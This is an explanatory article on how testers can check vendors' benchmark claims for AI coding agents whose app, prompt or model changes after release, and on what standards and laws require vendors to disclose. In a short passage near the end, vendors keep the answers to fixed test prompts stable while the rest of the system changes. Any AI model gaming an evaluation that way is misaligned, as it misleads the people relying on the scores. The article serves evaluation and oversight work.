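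The tester keeps the files each agent produced and full transcripts, including every tool call, error message and notice of a fallback model. The transcripts show whether an agent failed because it wrote bad code or because a request timed out. In their comment to NIST, the Princeton University researchers argue that safety checks need transcripts too. Using transcripts from a customer-service benchmark, they found that the most common violation was wrong charges and refunds, which the final accuracy scores did not show.

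The rules for handling a change could look like this:

| What the tester finds | What the tester does with the runs |
|---|---|
| No sign of a change | Combines all six |
| A change between two sessions | Reports the runs before and after it separately |
| A change during a session | Discards that session and splits the rest |
| A probe that changed at an unknown time | Discards all runs between the last old result and the first new one, and splits the rest |
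| A drop in the control's score beyond its usual noise | Looks for a change in the tasks or environment, then repeats the affected tasks with all three agents |
| Timeouts on the vendor's servers | Counts them as failures for the current product, but repeats the attempt for the pinned version |

The last rule treats the two versions differently because the tester is asking different questions about them. A timeout affects customers, but a tester checking what the pinned version can do wants to know whether it would have solved the task without the timeout.

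Here are some invented results:

| Session | Current product | Pinned version | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 March | 60.2% | 60.4% | 40.2% |
| 5 March | 59.4% | 59.0% | 39.2% |
| 8 March | 61.0% | 61.2% | 41.2% |
| 11 March | 55.8% | 60.0% | 40.4% |
| 14 March | 57.0% | 60.6% | 39.6% |
| 17 March | 56.4% | 59.4% | 40.0% |

On 11 March, the tester notices that the app has updated itself and that its prompt has changed. The release is dated 10 March in the vendor's log. Following the rules, the tester splits the series and reports 60.2% before the update and 56.4% after it. The average of all six runs is 58.3%, which is not an accurate score for either version.

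With an SD of 1.5 points, the drop of 3.8 points is about 3.1 standard errors, so it is very unlikely to be chance. The pinned version and the control each fell by only 0.2 points over the same period, so the servers and the tasks are unlikely causes. Subtracting the pinned version's change leaves a drop of 3.6 points, but it also adds that version's noise, so the remaining drop is only about 2.1 standard errors. The update is still the most likely cause, though the evidence is weaker than the first comparison suggests. The vendor's claim of 60% was accurate for the version it tested but no longer describes what customers get.

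This test takes 9,000 attempts, 6,000 of them on the vendor's product. Those 6,000 would cost $12,000 to $18,000 at the $2 to $3 per task that MarginLab's operator estimated for Claude Code. A buyer who only needs to detect a ten-point gap could use 100 tasks and three sessions. The SD between runs would rise to about 3.4 points, still small enough to detect that gap, and the 600 attempts on the vendor's product would cost $1,200 to $1,800.

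### The record that accompanies the score

The tester publishes a record with the result. For the current product in this example, it might contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | A customer with default settings gets 60% of tasks solved in one attempt |
| Product | Command-line app on the standard paid plan, automatic updates on |
| App version | 4.2.1 until 8 March, 4.3.0 from 11 March; hashes of the installed files attached |
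| Model | Alias requested and model name returned, saved for every request |
| Prompt | Text sent by the app attached; the vendor's server may add more |
| Settings | Medium effort (default); fallback to another model on (default), used in 3 of 3,000 attempts |
| Route | Vendor's own service, from Germany and Brazil; server location unknown |
| Tasks | Benchmark version 2.1.0, all 500 tasks; exact version of the test code |
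| Limits | 60 minutes, 8 processors and 16 GB of memory per task; no access to public solutions |
| Times | Start and end of every run and every request, in UTC |
| Probes | No change in the model; app and prompt changed between 8 and 11 March |
| Vendor's log | Release of 4.3.0 on 10 March; tester to check again on 17 May |
| Discarded runs | None |
| Result | 60.2% before the update, 56.4% after; three runs each, ±1.7 points for variation between runs |
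| Valid until | The next app release or a change of model |

Entries that mark a detail as unknown are as important as the others. A second tester who reads "Server location unknown" can see that a difference in routing remains possible. The second check of the vendor's log comes two months after the last run because vendors may take weeks to explain a fault.

### What standards and laws ask for

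The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science comes closest to this record in its advice to testers. It asks them to save the full logs, the model version, the provider, the exact version of the test code and all settings, and to label each run's purpose. It mentions timestamps when it defines metadata, but not in its list of things to record. Its guidance excludes agent evaluations, though the network says many of the practices apply to them. In *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's ISED likewise asks evaluators to specify the configuration they tested.

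Guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests detecting a badly served model by comparing early results with the developer's published scores and investigating large differences. This is sensible for measuring what a model can do. It could bias a test of a disputed claim by the developer, however, because a tester who investigates only disappointing scores will tend to end up agreeing with the developer. A tester checking such a claim should examine the setup just as carefully when the scores match.

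NIST's AI 800-2 draft is voluntary and covers language models and agents. Judging by Princeton's comment, it advises evaluators to document their settings, track their results, consider publishing scores for individual tasks and qualify their claims. It lists releasing transcripts as an emerging practice.

STREAM applies to companies' own reports on chemical and biological risks. A company has to state which instances of a model it tested, which safeguards were on, and whether any instance was identical to the one it released. If none was, it gets full credit only if it estimates how the capabilities of the tested instances differ from the released model's. It also has to report the number of runs and the statistical uncertainty. STREAM has no criteria for changes made after release.

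In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) give a checklist of what audit reports should state. It includes which version, components and scaffolding the auditors evaluated, when they will repeat the evaluation, and what changes would make it obsolete, such as substantial fine-tuning or a change in the system's components. For an agent that changes every few weeks, the list of changes that would make the evaluation obsolete may be the most useful line in the report. When Staufer, Yang and colleagues scored 20 existing reports from 0 to 2 on each feature, the average was 1.25 for describing what was evaluated but only 0.35 for describing the auditors' access and resources.

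The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has more force. Companies sign it voluntarily, but they can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, signatories must go through the Code's risk-management process before they significantly update an existing model or release a new one. They also submit a safety report on the model before release and update the report as risks evolve, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. The Code requires model evaluations to be reproducible. Under its transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025), signatories keep their documentation up to date and give relevant information to companies that build on the model. A company selling an agent based on someone else's model could benefit from this directly, but an outside tester might not.

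The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (European Commission, 2025) applies to providers of models with systemic risk "and not AI systems". An agent is a system built around a model, so a change to its scaffold could greatly alter its scores without counting as an update to the model.

California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, has a similar limit. Under *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, developers of frontier models must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. According to the law firm ZwillGen, the report includes the release date, supported languages and intended uses. A new system prompt in a coding app would probably not qualify as a substantially modified model. The section's 30-day deadline for publishing changes applies to a large developer's safety framework, not to its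 products.

| Document | Who follows it | On the version tested | On later changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST's AI 800-2 draft | Evaluators, voluntarily | Document settings and track results | No duty on vendors |
| STREAM | Authors of model reports, voluntarily | Say whether it is identical to the released model | Nothing after release |
| Audit Cards | Auditors, voluntarily | Name the version, components and scaffolding | Say when to repeat the audit and what would make it obsolete |
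| EU Code of Practice | Model developers that sign it | Make evaluations reproducible | Reassess risks before a significant update and keep documents current |
| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | Publish a report for each new model | Publish a report for a substantially modified model |

### Three triggers for disclosure

Words such as "significant" and "substantially" leave much of the decision to the vendor. Abraham and Bucknall note that the European Commission's guidelines offer one numerical test, based on how much computation a modification uses, but that it mainly applies to fine-tuning. Rewriting a system prompt uses no training computation at all. They propose to replace the vague terms with three triggers, each with its own duty:

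| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Evaluate the model again in full |
| Drift | A measurable change in answers to a large, fixed set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, classifiers, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) | Log the change within a fixed period |

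The component trigger would help agent testers most, because it does not depend on whether the vendor thinks the change matters. It would have covered the word limits that Anthropic added to Claude Code's prompt in April 2026, even though the company's own tests had shown no loss. It would also have covered OpenAI's cut to GPT-5.2's thinking time that January. The trigger would not delay security fixes, because the vendor can make the change first and log it afterwards. The log entry could give the date and the affected versions while leaving out details that might help an attacker.

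Claude Code's caching bug would have been harder to catch. How an app stores old reasoning is not clearly one of the listed components, and a fixed set of prompts would have revealed the bug only if it included sessions that had been idle for an hour. A rule for agents should therefore also list memory and context management.

Abraham and Bucknall do not set the thresholds. They expect vendors to resist the cost, but point out that makers of aircraft, drugs and medical devices already have to disclose changes. They warn that vendors could keep the answers to the fixed prompts stable while everything else changes, and suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some prompts secret.

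Their proposal includes legal protection for people who run benchmarks in good faith for governance, auditing or research. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the vendor within a set period. The notice would have to come after the test, or the vendor could prepare for the test. The commercial-purpose condition could exclude a company that tests an agent before buying it, even though that company has one of the most practical reasons to know whether the advertised score still holds.
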